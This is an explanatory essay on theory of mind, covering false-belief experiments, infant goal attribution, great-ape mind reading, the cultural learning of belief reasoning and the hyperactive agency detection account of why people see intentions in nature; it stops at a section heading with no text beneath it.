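# Theory of mind and the habit of seeing intentions in nature and in the origin of the universe

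## What do theory of mind, agency and purpose mean?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute intentions, desires and beliefs to others and use them to predict what others will do. Premack and Woodruff (1978), two psychologists who worked with chimpanzees, introduced the phrase. They called the ability a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because inferring them allows people to predict behaviour. They thought purpose was the state people attribute most often. Adults attribute mental states all day, as when someone sees a friend patting coat pockets at a front door and supposes that the friend wants the keys and thinks they are in the coat. People also attribute mental states to pets, the weather, evolution and the universe as a whole, and psychologists and philosophers disagree about why they do so and how often it misleads them.

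People can explain a storm that sinks a fishing boat in several ways. A meteorologist might say that air flowed towards an area of very low pressure, the wind raised the sea, and the waves filled the boat. Someone on the quay might say that the storm came to keep the boat from landing. This is a teleological explanation, one that accounts for why something exists or happens by what it is for. It gives the storm a goal without referring to anyone's thoughts. The captain's brother might say that a god believed the captain had broken a vow, grew angry and wanted to punish him. This explanation includes a belief, which could be mistaken, since the captain may have kept the vow. It is also an example of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human form or human mental states to something that is not human.

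To tell such a story, the brother has to do several things that psychologists test separately. He has to notice that an agent is at work and identify its goal. He also has to attribute beliefs and desires to it, which is theory of mind in the full sense. An agent here is something that acts to bring about goals, whether or not it has conscious thoughts. Beier and Carey (2013) use the narrower term "intentional agent" for entities with mental states directed towards the world, so a thing without a mind cannot be one. The wider definition has the advantage of leaving open whether a thing with a goal also has a mind, which is the point in dispute for evolution and the cosmos. Beier and Carey also conclude that infants have more than one way of spotting agents. One mechanism responds when a thing reacts to the infant's own behaviour, and another when the infant watches two other parties react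 to each other.

### The false-belief test

Because most beliefs match the facts, an observer can usually predict where a thirsty person will go for milk from where the milk is, without considering what the person thinks. To test whether a child understands belief, an experimenter therefore needs a case in which someone's belief is false. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised one in 1983, about a boy called Maxi whose mother moves his chocolate while he is out of the room. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, adapted it for two dolls, and their version became the standard one.

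The experimenter first checks that the child knows which doll is Sally and which is Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for her marble. A child passes by pointing to the basket, because that is where Sally believes the marble is. A child who points to the box has answered with the marble's real location and ignored Sally's belief. The experimenter then asks two control questions: where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning. If the child answers both correctly, a wrong answer about Sally cannot come from misunderstanding or forgetting the story.

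All 61 children in the study answered the control questions correctly. Of the 27 typically developing children, whose average age was about four and a half, 23 passed the question about Sally on both trials, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children failed it both times, each pointing to where the marble really was. Baron-Cohen and his co-authors concluded that autistic children as a group fail to use a theory of mind, though they drew attention to the four who passed.

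Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found that children move from below chance to above chance during the preschool years, across countries and variations of the task. Younger children score below chance because, instead of guessing, they consistently say that Maxi will look where the chocolate is now. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children understand that two people can want different things well before they understand that someone can believe something false.

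Both failing and passing the test can mislead. A child may fail for other reasons, because Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child must also follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both hiding places, and understand that "where will Sally look" is about what she will do, not what she ought to do. Medical Xpress (2021) reported experiments by the psychologist William Fabricius and colleagues that added a third box to the Maxi story. Young children then split evenly between the two empty boxes. They may have reasoned only that Maxi did not see the move and so would get it wrong, which produces the right answer by luck when there are two boxes. This result is hard to reconcile with the 1985 study, whose second trial also offered three places (basket, box and the experimenter's pocket). Children who merely picked an empty place should have failed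 that trial about half the time, but most passed.

Researchers also disagree about theory of mind in infants. *Reasoning about Instrumental and Communicative Agency in Human Infancy* (Jacob and Gergely, 2012) reviews experiments that measure how long infants look instead of asking them questions. In one, 15-month-olds looked longer when a woman with a false belief about a toy's location reached for the box where it really was, as if they had expected her to act on her belief. Newer and larger work gives less support. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) tracked the anticipatory glances of 521 toddlers between 18 and 27 months and of 703 adults. The adults' glances differed depending on whether the person they watched knew something or not. The toddlers' glances did not, although toddlers in pilot studies had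 looked ahead to where a person's goal would take them. Telling knowledge from ignorance should be easier than understanding false belief. The toddlers' results suggest that recognizing someone's goal and recognizing what they know or believe are different skills.

### Reading goals without minds

György Gergely and three colleagues had already produced evidence on goals alone in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). Twelve-month-olds watched a computer animation in which a small circle approached a large one, jumped over a rectangular barrier between them and stopped against the large circle. Once the infants had seen the scene enough times to lose interest, the experimenters removed the barrier and showed two new scenes. In one, the small circle jumped as before, although nothing was in its way, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

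Infants generally look longer at what they do not expect. If they had learned only the shape of the movement, they should have looked longer at the straight path, which they had never seen. Instead, they looked longer at the familiar jump. The natural interpretation is that they took the small circle to be trying to reach the large one, and found it odd that it jumped when nothing was in the way. A control group rules out the simpler explanation that infants just find jumps more interesting. These infants saw the same jump from the beginning, but with no barrier in the way. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes a version in which the block stood behind the small circle. The control infants had never seen the jump serve a purpose, and they showed no preference for either test scene.

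The 1995 paper took this as proof that infants attribute intentions to a rational agent. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, thought the data showed that infants attribute a goal, but gave no sign that they attribute belief, desire or rationality. In their view, taking the shortest path is a mark of motor competence. They also asked how infants would interpret a ball that jumped higher than it needed to clear the barrier, or turned somersaults on the way over. Requiring a thing to be rational before anyone can credit it with intentions would rule out irrational agents, which plainly exist.

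Two members of the original team, Csibra and Gergely (1998), proposed a simpler interpretation in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*. In their account, the infant takes a "teleological stance", reading an action as an efficient means to a goal without attributing thoughts to whoever performs it. This interpretation uses the action, the end state and the physical constraints. An end state explains an action if the action is the most justifiable way of reaching it that the constraints allow. The infant can see or foresee all three in the world and need not assume that the circle has any of them in mind. Csibra and Gergely illustrate the contrast with the old joke about why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its outcome, while "it wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a mental state that came before it.

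They concede that the experiment cannot rule out that infants attribute thoughts to the circle, since an infant who thought the circle wanted something would look at the same scenes for just as long. But the looking times can be explained without assuming this. Csibra describes a later variation in which a large ball chases a small one and never catches it on screen, and 12-month-olds still behaved as though they had worked out the large ball's goal. Jacob and Gergely cite studies in which infants of six and nine months attributed goals to things without minds, such as boxes, robots and flat shapes, provided that these adjusted their path sensibly when circumstances changed.

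The teleological stance, which considers only goals and surroundings, cannot explain why Sally looks for her marble in the basket. The marble is in the box, so the efficient route to it leads there, and an observer using this stance will expect her to take it, which is the mistake three-year-olds make. Her trip to the basket makes sense only if the observer recognizes that she believes the marble is still there. Csibra and Gergely compare this step to the introduction of imaginary numbers, which allowed people to take square roots of negative numbers. On their account, children come to reason about beliefs and desires by extending their reasoning about goals, which is still sufficient by itself when beliefs are true.

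### Dennett's three stances

The phrase "intentional stance" in the title of the 1995 paper comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) set out three strategies for predicting what a thing will do.

We take the physical stance when we predict what a thing will do from its physical condition and the laws of nature, as when we predict that a branch will break when the snow comes. We take the design stance when we ignore a thing's insides and assume that it will perform its function. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, gives the example of a traveller who sets an alarm clock in a motel and relies on it to ring without thinking about how it works. We take the intentional stance when we assume that a thing is rational and has certain information and goals, and then work out the best thing for it to do. Dennett's example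 is a chess computer. Its opponent can't trace its circuits, and by 1971 the best machines were too complicated for even their designers to predict from the program, but an opponent can still work out the strongest move and expect the computer to play it.

A prediction from design fails if a clock is broken. A prediction from rationality fails if a game-playing machine is broken, and also if it works properly but its designers made it play badly. Only the physical stance can predict a breakdown. Csibra's teleological stance, like the intentional stance, interprets events by their goals, but it leaves out mental states.

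Dennett held that the choice between stances is pragmatic and not right or wrong in itself. Calling the computer an intentional system means that ascribing beliefs to it helps predict its moves, whether or not it really has any. He accepted that treating unfamiliar creatures this way is a kind of anthropomorphism, but called it "conceptually innocent" because it attributes only rationality, perception and action to them, not peculiarly human hopes and foibles. He expected the intentional stance to work where there is reason to assume good design and the other two stances are impractical. It suits animals because natural selection has fitted them to their surroundings. For example, it predicts that a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at the other will go to the cheese.

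Storms meet half of that condition. Predicting one from the physics is laborious, but we have no reason to assume that a storm is well designed for some end, so its supposed goals don't help us predict where it will go next. Dennett's chess player only needs to predict the next move, but the captain's brother wants to know why the storm happened, and that explanation has to be true of the past as well as useful.

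### Three senses of "for"

Statements about purpose are also ambiguous, because the word "for" can refer to a maker's intention, a use that somebody found, or an effect that natural selection favoured. A boat's rudder is for steering because the boatbuilder put it there to do that. Local crews may say that a cove is for sheltering in bad weather, but the sea formed the cove and nobody made it for that use. Fish have gills for taking up oxygen, though no one fitted them. Fish have such gills now because ancestors whose gills took up oxygen better left more offspring. Philosophers call this third kind of purpose a selected-effect function.

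The boatbuilder's intention explains why the rudder is there, and selection explains why the gills are there. The crews' use of the cove does not explain why the cove is there, since it would exist even if no boat had ever entered it. "The cove is for shelter" is therefore true as a description of how people use the cove but false as a teleological explanation. If a farmer turns an old hull upside down and keeps hens under it, the hull is for hens in the sense of how it is used, but still for floating in the sense that explains why it was made.

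The two meanings also call for different evidence. A claim about a maker's purpose needs evidence that the maker existed and had that purpose in mind. A claim about selection needs a history in which the trait made a difference to survival or reproduction, but it doesn't require anyone to have intended the trait. Because the same word covers both, it is easy to start with what gills are for and conclude that someone intended them to exist.

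Natural selection cannot give a storm a purpose, because storms do not reproduce. A salvage crew may find a use for the wreck, but that does not explain why the storm came. "The storm came to sink the boat" could be an explanation only if a maker intended the storm to do so. Explaining the storm by air pressure does not rule out such an intention. If a rival had bored a hole in the hull, both the water coming through the hole and the rival's plan would explain the sinking. People would believe in the plan because of evidence such as a drill, a quarrel or a witness. The argument about a god behind the weather, or a purpose behind the universe, is over whether comparable evidence exists or whether people assume a plan out of habit. The habit works well with people and animals, but the question is when people misapply it and how anyone could tell.

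## What did the ability to read intentions evolve to do?

An ability's selected-effect function is what it evolved to do. The function of reading intentions matters when people see intentions in storms or in the origin of the universe, because an ability that spread by working on one kind of thing may fail on another. Researchers cannot test extinct apes, so they compare living species. If reading intentions is useful in a certain way of life, animals that live that way should be good at it. If close relatives share the ability, their common ancestor probably had it too.

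### Rivals, partners and pupils

In *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey made the influential early proposal that the hard problems apes face come from other members of their group. He had spent two months watching gorillas in the Virunga mountains of central Africa, where they had plenty of food within reach and almost no predators. Yet apes do well on laboratory tests of reasoning, and they seemed far more ingenious than such a life required. Humphrey argued that to displace a rival or keep an ally, an ape has to work out how the other will respond, while the other does the same. He compared this to chess, in which a player has to revise the plan after every reply.

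Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten gave this line of thought its usual name with the book they edited, *Machiavellian Intelligence* (1988). They had watched baboons in South Africa, where a young male once came upon an adult female who had just dug a corm, a starchy underground stem, out of hard ground. He looked around and screamed. His mother, who had been out of sight, ran up and chased the female away, and he ate the corm. He may have wanted his mother to believe that the female had attacked him, or he may only have learned that screaming near someone with food tends to leave the food unguarded. The same doubt applies to nearly every experiment on mind reading in animals. If the Machiavellian hypothesis is right, the best mind readers should be species with shifting ranks and alliances, such as chimpanzees and baboons, and they should show the skill most clearly when they compete.

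Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who has worked with apes and children, argues that cooperation played the main role in the evolution of human mind reading. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* (Sauciuc and Persson, 2023) describes and criticises his theory. On Tomasello's account, climate change about 400,000 years ago forced *Homo heidelbergensis*, an extinct human species, to scavenge and hunt large animals in twos and threes. Hunters who depended on a partner for food needed to form joint goals, follow the partner's attention, and care what the partner thought of them. Tomasello calls the resulting skills and motives shared intentionality. They include recursive mind reading, in which each person knows that the other knows. He thinks that about 150,000 years ago groups grew and people had to cooperate with strangers,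 which produced shared conventions and norms. Apes never lived this way, so he expects them to lack shared intentionality. They may understand what others want and see, but he expects them to use this understanding for their own ends and to do badly when someone is trying to help them.

Others stress teaching and communication, since it is easier to tell someone something useful if you know what they don't know. This view overlaps with Tomasello's and suggests looking for mind reading in species that inform one another. Teaching alone is weak evidence of mind reading, though, because meerkats can evidently teach in sensible stages without any idea of what their pupils know. Alex Thornton and Katherine McAuliffe reported in 2006 that adult meerkats bring the youngest pups dead scorpions, then disabled ones, and finally live ones. The adults go by the pups' begging calls, which change with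 age. When the researchers played recordings of older pups to a group with young pups, the adults brought more live prey.

These advantages are compatible, because an animal that can predict a rival can also predict an ally. The proposals differ most in what they imply about the other great apes. If rivalry was enough for the ability to evolve, chimpanzees should read minds fairly well, but if it grew out of human cooperation, they should do much worse than young children.

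### What other apes understand

Premack and Woodruff based their 1978 paper on one adult chimpanzee, Sarah. They showed her videotapes of a person struggling, for example, to reach bananas, get out of a locked cage or warm up beside a broken heater. They then gave her photographs, and she consistently chose the one that showed a solution, such as a key for the cage. Premack and Woodruff inferred that she saw each tape as a problem and understood what the person was trying to do. In a further test she tended to pick solutions for a trainer she liked and mishaps for one she disliked.

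Sarah had lived with people for years, however, and may have just linked keys with locks. Dennett replied at the time that such a test must be new to the animal, because an animal with relevant experience may be repeating whatever brought a reward before (Tauzin, 2025, *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*). Later experimenters tried to meet this demand. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes one study in which a person on a stool fed a chimpanzee, then stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food. The chimpanzees usually rushed to the bucket ahead of the person. They stayed put for longer if a walkie-talkie had just called from the same direction or someone had thrown a clipboard that landed there. The person moved the same way with or without these events, so the chimpanzees seem to have responded to the person's likely goal.

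In 2001, Brian Hare, Josep Call and Tomasello tested whether chimpanzees keep track of what others know by letting two of them compete for food. A lower-ranking chimpanzee watched a person hide food and could see whether a dominant rival was watching too. It went for the food more often when the rival had not seen where it was hidden. This fits Humphrey's view that the skill helps animals compete. It doesn't show that chimpanzees understand false belief, and for years apes failed every test in which they had to show this by choosing food.

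Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, measured apes' glances instead of their choices. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans sipped diluted juice and watched films while a camera tracked their eyes. In one film, a person in a King Kong suit attacks a man and hides in one of two haystacks. Two practice scenes showed that the man searches wherever he has seen King Kong hide. In the test scene, King Kong moves to the other haystack. Some apes saw a version in which the man watches the move, and others saw one in which he misses it. In both, King Kong then runs off while the man is away. When the man came back, an ape that understood his false belief should have glanced at the haystack where he thought King Kong was. Since King Kong had gone, an ape couldn't get this right by looking at where King Kong really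 was. A second film told a similar story about a stolen stone and two boxes.

Forty apes watched the first film. Ten looked at neither haystack while the man approached, and 20 of the other 30 looked first at the one he had in mind. Guessing would produce a split that uneven about one time in ten. In the second film, 17 of the 22 apes who looked at either box chose the right one first, which guessing would produce less than one time in fifty. The effect was even clearer among the 29 apes who saw both films. Krupenye and his co-authors concluded that the understanding of belief is probably at least as old as the last common ancestor of humans and the other great apes, which lived more than ten million years ago, long before the hunters in Tomasello's account.

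A simpler explanation is that an ape could get the right answer without attributing any belief, by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledged that every test of this type is open to that reading. They argued that apes are unlikely to have learned a rule for scenes as strange as a man hunting King Kong in a haystack, but this rule is general enough to cover such scenes.

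Fumihiro Kano, Christopher Krupenye and others designed a better test in 2019. Apes first handled a barrier that looked solid from a distance. For some it was solid, while others could see through it up close. All then watched a film in which an object moved while a man stood behind such a barrier. Only apes that knew the barrier as solid tended to look where the man would have wrongly expected the object to be. If the apes had followed a rule based on the appearance of the man's eyes and the barrier, both groups would have looked in the same place, so they seem to have used their own experience to judge what he could see. Not every social animal does this, and *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result.

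The newest evidence comes from bonobos that had to act on what a partner knew. In *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested three males, Kanzi, Nyota and Teco. Each bonobo watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups and got the food if his human partner found it. The partner sat behind a screen while the food was hidden. The screen had a window on 24 trials and no window on 24. The partner then said, "Hmm, where is the [item]?" and waited ten seconds. The odds that a bonobo would point to the food were about three and a half times as high when the partner had not seen it hidden, and the bonobos also pointed sooner.

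Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) that "at least two of three bonobos" had communicated more with the ignorant partner. She had found something similar in the wild, where chimpanzees gave more alarm calls about a snake when their companions did not know it was there. Townrow and Krupenye point out that such callers might only have been reacting to their companions' behaviour or to their own excitement, so they used a calm, controlled setting.

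Critics have proposed two ways a bonobo could pass the test without any idea of ignorance. Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, compare the bonobo to a prisoner chained in a dungeon with the key lying outside the window. When a stranger walks past, the prisoner will bang on the window and point at the key despite having no idea what the stranger knows. Similarly, a bonobo might recognise when a partner has seen the food, have no other view of the partner's mind, and point by default. Tauzin suggests that the bonobos simply learned from reward. In training, the partner always found the food without help, so the bonobos would have learned not to point. The trials with a window looked much like training. On the other trials, a partner who had to guess among three cups would find the food only a third of the time, and the bonobos may have learned that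 pointing improved their chances of a reward.

Royka and Santos propose testing what apes expect of an ignorant person. An ape that understands ignorance should be surprised when someone who didn't see a reward being hidden finds it straight away among 50 hiding places. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, endorsed the idea and acknowledged that their own experiment could not exclude the rival interpretation by itself. They still think ignorance is the better interpretation, because apes seem to track beliefs in other tests. For example, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017), in *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, found that apes helping a person get at an object behaved differently, as a group, depending on whether the person's belief was true or false.

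There is strong evidence that apes read goals and good evidence that they keep track of what others have seen. The evidence on false belief is suggestive, since it rests mostly on glances in a few small samples. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a sharp divide between humans and other apes. Sauciuc and Persson find that apes that grew up with more human contact follow pointing better, and that some apes learn to follow it after about a dozen exposures, though they do not claim that apes cooperate as well as people do. They also cite a comparison of human and chimpanzee infants, with each species raised in three settings, in which joint attention to an object varied within both species and overlapped between them.

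The rivalry hypothesis also has trouble explaining orangutans. They live mostly alone, so they should be worse at reading minds than chimpanzees, yet Krupenye and colleagues found no difference between species. They tested only seven orangutans, however, so they could have detected only a large difference. Simpler skills are more widespread. According to *The Matter of Non-Avian Reptile Sentience, and Why It "Matters" to Them*, animals that follow another's gaze include goats, ravens and the red-footed tortoise, which does not live in complex social groups. But following a gaze may require only a sense of where lines of sight lead.

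### Brains, groups and fruit

Minds are difficult to test, so researchers compare brains instead. According to the social brain hypothesis, primates evolved unusually large brains to cope with life in complex groups. The best-known support for this came in 1992, when the anthropologist Robin Dunbar showed that primates with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. By extending the trend to humans, he estimated a group size of about 150, now known as Dunbar's number.

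Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham repeated the comparison in 2017 with more than 140 primate species and a newer family tree. They used the tree to account for ancestry, because closely related species resemble each other and do not count as independent cases. After they also adjusted for body size, diet predicted brain size but their measures of social life did not. Fruit eaters had brains about 25 per cent larger than those of leaf eaters of the same weight. Fruit is scattered and ripens at different times, so finding it may require a better memory, and it also provides the energy to run a large brain.

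Later work has not restored support for the link with group size, but it has also made the alternative less certain. Lauren Powell, Karin Isler and Robert Barton, also in 2017, ran the analysis on two large datasets and found associations with diet and the size of an animal's range, but little sign that group size had an effect. Their results also differed between the datasets even when both covered the same species, which made them doubt that such correlations can reveal what brains evolved for. In 2021 Patrik Lindenfors, Andreas Wartel and Johan Lind recalculated Dunbar's number, with margins of error that reached as low as two people and as high as 520. In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner published a mathematical model of human brain growth. It best matched real brains and bodies when about 60 per cent of the challenges were ecological, 30 per cent were cooperative, 10 per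 cent were competition between groups, and none were competition between individuals, which is central to the Machiavellian hypothesis.

These findings weaken the social brain hypothesis as an account of brain size, but they have less bearing on mind reading. Group size is a crude measure of how hard an animal's social life is, and total brain size is a crude measure of any single skill. Primates might have evolved large brains to find fruit and then used them to read each other's intentions. If so, mind reading would have needed no extra brain tissue, and comparisons of brain size across species could not detect its evolution.

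### Is mind reading taught?

All of these proposals assume that people inherit the ability through their genes. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith questioned this in *The Cultural Evolution of Mind Reading* (2014), comparing reading minds to reading print. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, too short a time for genes for literacy to evolve, yet literate adults read effortlessly and use particular parts of the brain to do so. Heyes and Frith think children learn to reason about beliefs in a similar way, over years, with help from adults who explain what people think and want. They allow that genetic evolution may have given us a simpler, automatic ability to anticipate behaviour, but they think the full skill spread because groups that taught it did better.

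Several findings fit the idea that people partly learn to read minds. Claire Hughes and colleagues tested 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins in 2005 and traced most of the differences in this ability to the children's surroundings, not their genes. This explains why some children are better than others, but not why nearly all acquire the skill. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported in 2009 on deaf adults in Nicaragua who had created a new sign language as children. The oldest signers had few signs for thinking and knowing and did poorly on false-belief tests. Two years later they had picked up more of these signs and did better.

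The age at which children begin to attribute false beliefs also varies between cultures. According to *Understanding others' preferences*, several studies in Samoa found that children did not do so before adolescence, and children in Vanuatu and Tonga were also late. Adults in these societies consider it improper to speculate aloud about what others think, so children may get less practice. Some children may also guess correctly but not say so because they know such guesses are considered rude. Another Samoan study had different results, and developmental researchers advise caution.

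The case against the idea that children are taught to read minds rests largely on infants. If children understand false belief before they can follow a conversation about it, nobody can have taught them. A 2007 study by Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra, which Krupenye's team later adapted for apes, seemed to show such early understanding. Two-year-olds glanced towards the place where a person wrongly believed an object to be. According to *Do autistic adults spontaneously reason about belief?*, the study was small, used a single test scene per child and lost 44 per cent of the infants. The same paper describes Heyes's alternative explanation, which she calls submentalizing: viewers may look in the right place because the actor's turning head distracts them from what happens to the object. Krupenye and colleagues checked for this and found that their apes had followed the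 object's every move.

Other laboratories could not repeat the infant result. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed twice, with 48 two- and three-year-olds and with 78 children aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 toddlers, keeping as close as they could to the original films. Their team included two of the original authors. Even when the person's belief was true, only about half of the toddlers looked to the right place. The method had therefore failed to get them to predict an action at all, so it could not show whether they understood belief.

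In ManyBabies 2, Schuwerk and 46 other laboratories tried again with better films, testing whether viewers expect a character who knows something to act differently from one who doesn't. Zimmer (2025) reprints the full manuscript in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. In the films, a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. The mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear either sees all this or is away and returns after the mouse has settled. The bear then enters the tunnel, and for four seconds the viewer can only guess where it will come out. The share of that time adults spent looking at the exit by the mouse's box was about 20 percentage points higher when the bear knew where the mouse was than when it didn't.

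Toddlers did the opposite. They looked at the mouse's exit about ten points more when the bear did *not* know, although the evidence for any difference in where they looked first was weak. No theory of early mind reading accounts for this. Usable data are hard to get at this age, and the laboratories had left out 288 of the 809 toddlers they tested. Members of the ManyBabies consortium report in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) that several of its large studies of infants gave null or reversed results. They write that in such cases it is hard to tell whether the ability is missing or the method is at fault.

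The infant evidence therefore no longer counts strongly against the view that people learn to reason about beliefs from others, though it doesn't establish that view either. Another of Zimmer's studies fits the view. It found that children of 27 months could already tell "know" from "think", well before the age at which most pass a false-belief test, so they may have the words before the full concept. The apes' success is harder for Heyes and Frith to explain, since nobody teaches chimpanzees about beliefs. But that success came from the method that has failed with toddlers, and it may reflect only the simple starting abilities that Heyes and Frith allow. The evidence for an evolved ability to read goals is much stronger. The ability appears in infants and in other apes, and no one has made a serious case that it has to be taught.

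### Readings that meet a reply

Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology and Evolution*, separates an ability to read goals, suited to prey and predators, from an ability to read beliefs, suited to other people. A hunter, for example, has to predict where an antelope will run but has little need to know what it believes. This division fits the evidence well, and it extends the targets of intention reading beyond the group to other animals.

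On all of these accounts, mind reading is directed at living individuals, whose later behavior can show whether a guess about them was right. A chimpanzee that misjudges what a rival has seen loses the food within seconds. A hunter who misreads a partner goes hungry, and a teacher who overrates a pupil sees the pupil get it wrong. Even if mind reading is a taught skill, the child who expects Sally to go to the box sees her walk to the basket. The feedback is far from perfect, because people lie and some motives stay hidden, but someone who deals with the same people every day has many chances to discover a wrong guess.

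Humphrey noticed in 1976 that people also try to bargain with nature, through prayer and sacrifice, as though it could keep its side of a deal. Plants do respond to a gardener's care, which comes close to a reply, but the weather does not respond to offerings. If the captain's brother makes an offering to the angry god, he can conclude from a calm sea that the god has forgiven the family, or from another storm that the god wants more.

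## Why do people see minds in things that have none?

People who believe in an angry storm god get no reply from the weather that could correct them, which helps explain why the belief survives but not how it began. Psychologists disagree about how it began. Some think evolution made people so quick to detect agents that they detect some that aren't there. Others think people perceive the agents they already expect, or see minds in things when they want an explanation, some control or company.

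### A film about two triangles and a disc

In the best-known demonstration, Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed undergraduate women a two-and-a-half-minute silent film. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved in and around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. They made the film by moving cardboard shapes slightly between exposures. They asked the first group of 34 viewers only to write down what happened.

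Thirty-three of the 34 described living things, nearly always people, but birds in two cases. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man goes to meet a girl, who turns up with another man. The men fight, the couple escapes, and the first man breaks down the walls in a rage. One woman described the shapes almost entirely in geometric terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" at one point.

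Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as people. All but one used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle, and half thought the triangles were two men fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. One viewer wrote about Man, Woman and Evil in the grip of Fate, another about a prisoner escaping his executioner, and another about parents quarrelling over a child.

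The stories closely followed the movements. When one triangle rushes up to another and stops on contact, and the other then moves off in the same direction, viewers see a blow. When the film is run backwards, they see the victim as the attacker. Viewers always thought the shapes moved the door, because the shapes also moved by themselves and the door never did.

Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, object that the women who watched Heider and Simmel's film were using mind reading properly. Heider and Simmel made their shapes move like agents, and only living things and things designed to imitate them move that way. Later experimenters found that viewers stop seeing agents when one of the cues to agency is missing. The women also did not believe the triangles were alive. Willard and Russell-Wilks think they were describing the scene they took the experimenters to be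 portraying, so the only minds they detected were the experimenters'.

Heider and Simmel's own outline of the film supports this objection. It lists scenes in which the triangles "fight" and one "chases" the disc, and they explain that a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow. Later researchers have also used films designed to show social events. For example, *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* reports an attempt to reproduce the 1944 findings with 32 new videos, all designed to depict social plots. Such films show how few cues people need to recognise an agent, since a triangle has no face, voice or limbs. They cannot show that people see agents where there are no signs of any. To test that, an experimenter has to show people something that nobody designed to depict an agent.

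### Boulders, bears and false alarms

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued in 1980, and at greater length in *Faces in the Clouds* (1993), that people see agents where there are none, and that religion is a result. He thought that most of what we see and hear is ambiguous and that other people matter most to us. We therefore first try interpreting things as human, since we gain a lot if we are right and lose little if we are wrong. Similarly, a hiker who mistakes a boulder for a bear loses a few seconds, but the reverse mistake could be fatal.

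In 2000 the psychologist Justin Barrett developed this idea by proposing that people have a mental mechanism, which became known as the hyperactive agency detection device, or HADD. He argued that it evolved to detect predators, prey and other people, and that it tends to detect them even when they are absent. In his account, a snapping branch can trigger the device, and people then use theory of mind to attribute beliefs and desires to the supposed agent. Barrett and the anthropologist Jonathan Lanman accepted that people don't invent a god each time leaves rustle. People usually look again and dismiss the alarm. When they can't explain it away, they may connect it with a spirit they have already heard of, and so become surer that the spirit exists.

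The evolutionary argument for HADD comes from error-management theory, which concerns mistakes with unequal costs. Suppose that a walker hears a rustle and has to decide whether to run. Let p be the probability that a predator made the noise. Let Cf be the cost of a false alarm, which is running from nothing, and Cm the cost of a miss, which is staying put when a predator is there. Counting only the costs of mistakes, running has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cf, and staying has an expected cost of p × Cm. Running is the better choice when

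(1 − p) × Cf < p × Cm

Adding p × Cf to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

If running from a harmless rustle and ignoring a predator are equally harmful mistakes, a walker should run only when a predator is more likely than not. If ignoring a predator is 99 times as harmful, the walker should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. Suppose a predator makes two of every 100 rustles. A walker who always runs does so needlessly 98 times, for 98 units of harm. A walker who never runs makes only two mistakes, but they add up to 198 units of harm. Always running is therefore better, even though it is wrong far more often.

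This shows when the walker should run, but not what the walker should believe. At 2 per cent, the walker should run while thinking that it was probably the wind, just as people insure their houses without expecting them to burn down. Beliefs also guide many actions, which require different amounts of evidence. The walker should want much better evidence before shooting an arrow into the bush, which might hit a friend, than before running. A walker who keeps the 2 per cent in mind can get both decisions right, but one who becomes convinced that a predator is there will run and may also shoot. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson stressed this distinction between cautious behaviour and biased belief in 2010.

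A defender of HADD can reply that a walker has no time to calculate, and that evolution may have built the caution into perception. That is possible, but the arithmetic doesn't show that it happened. The arithmetic also makes HADD harder to test, because when one mistake is worse than the other, any sensible person will lean towards the less harmful one. McKay pointed this out to Maij, van Schie and van Elk, who report it in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (2019). An inborn bias would be evident only if people still leaned towards seeing agents when both mistakes were equally harmful.

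### Testing the alarm

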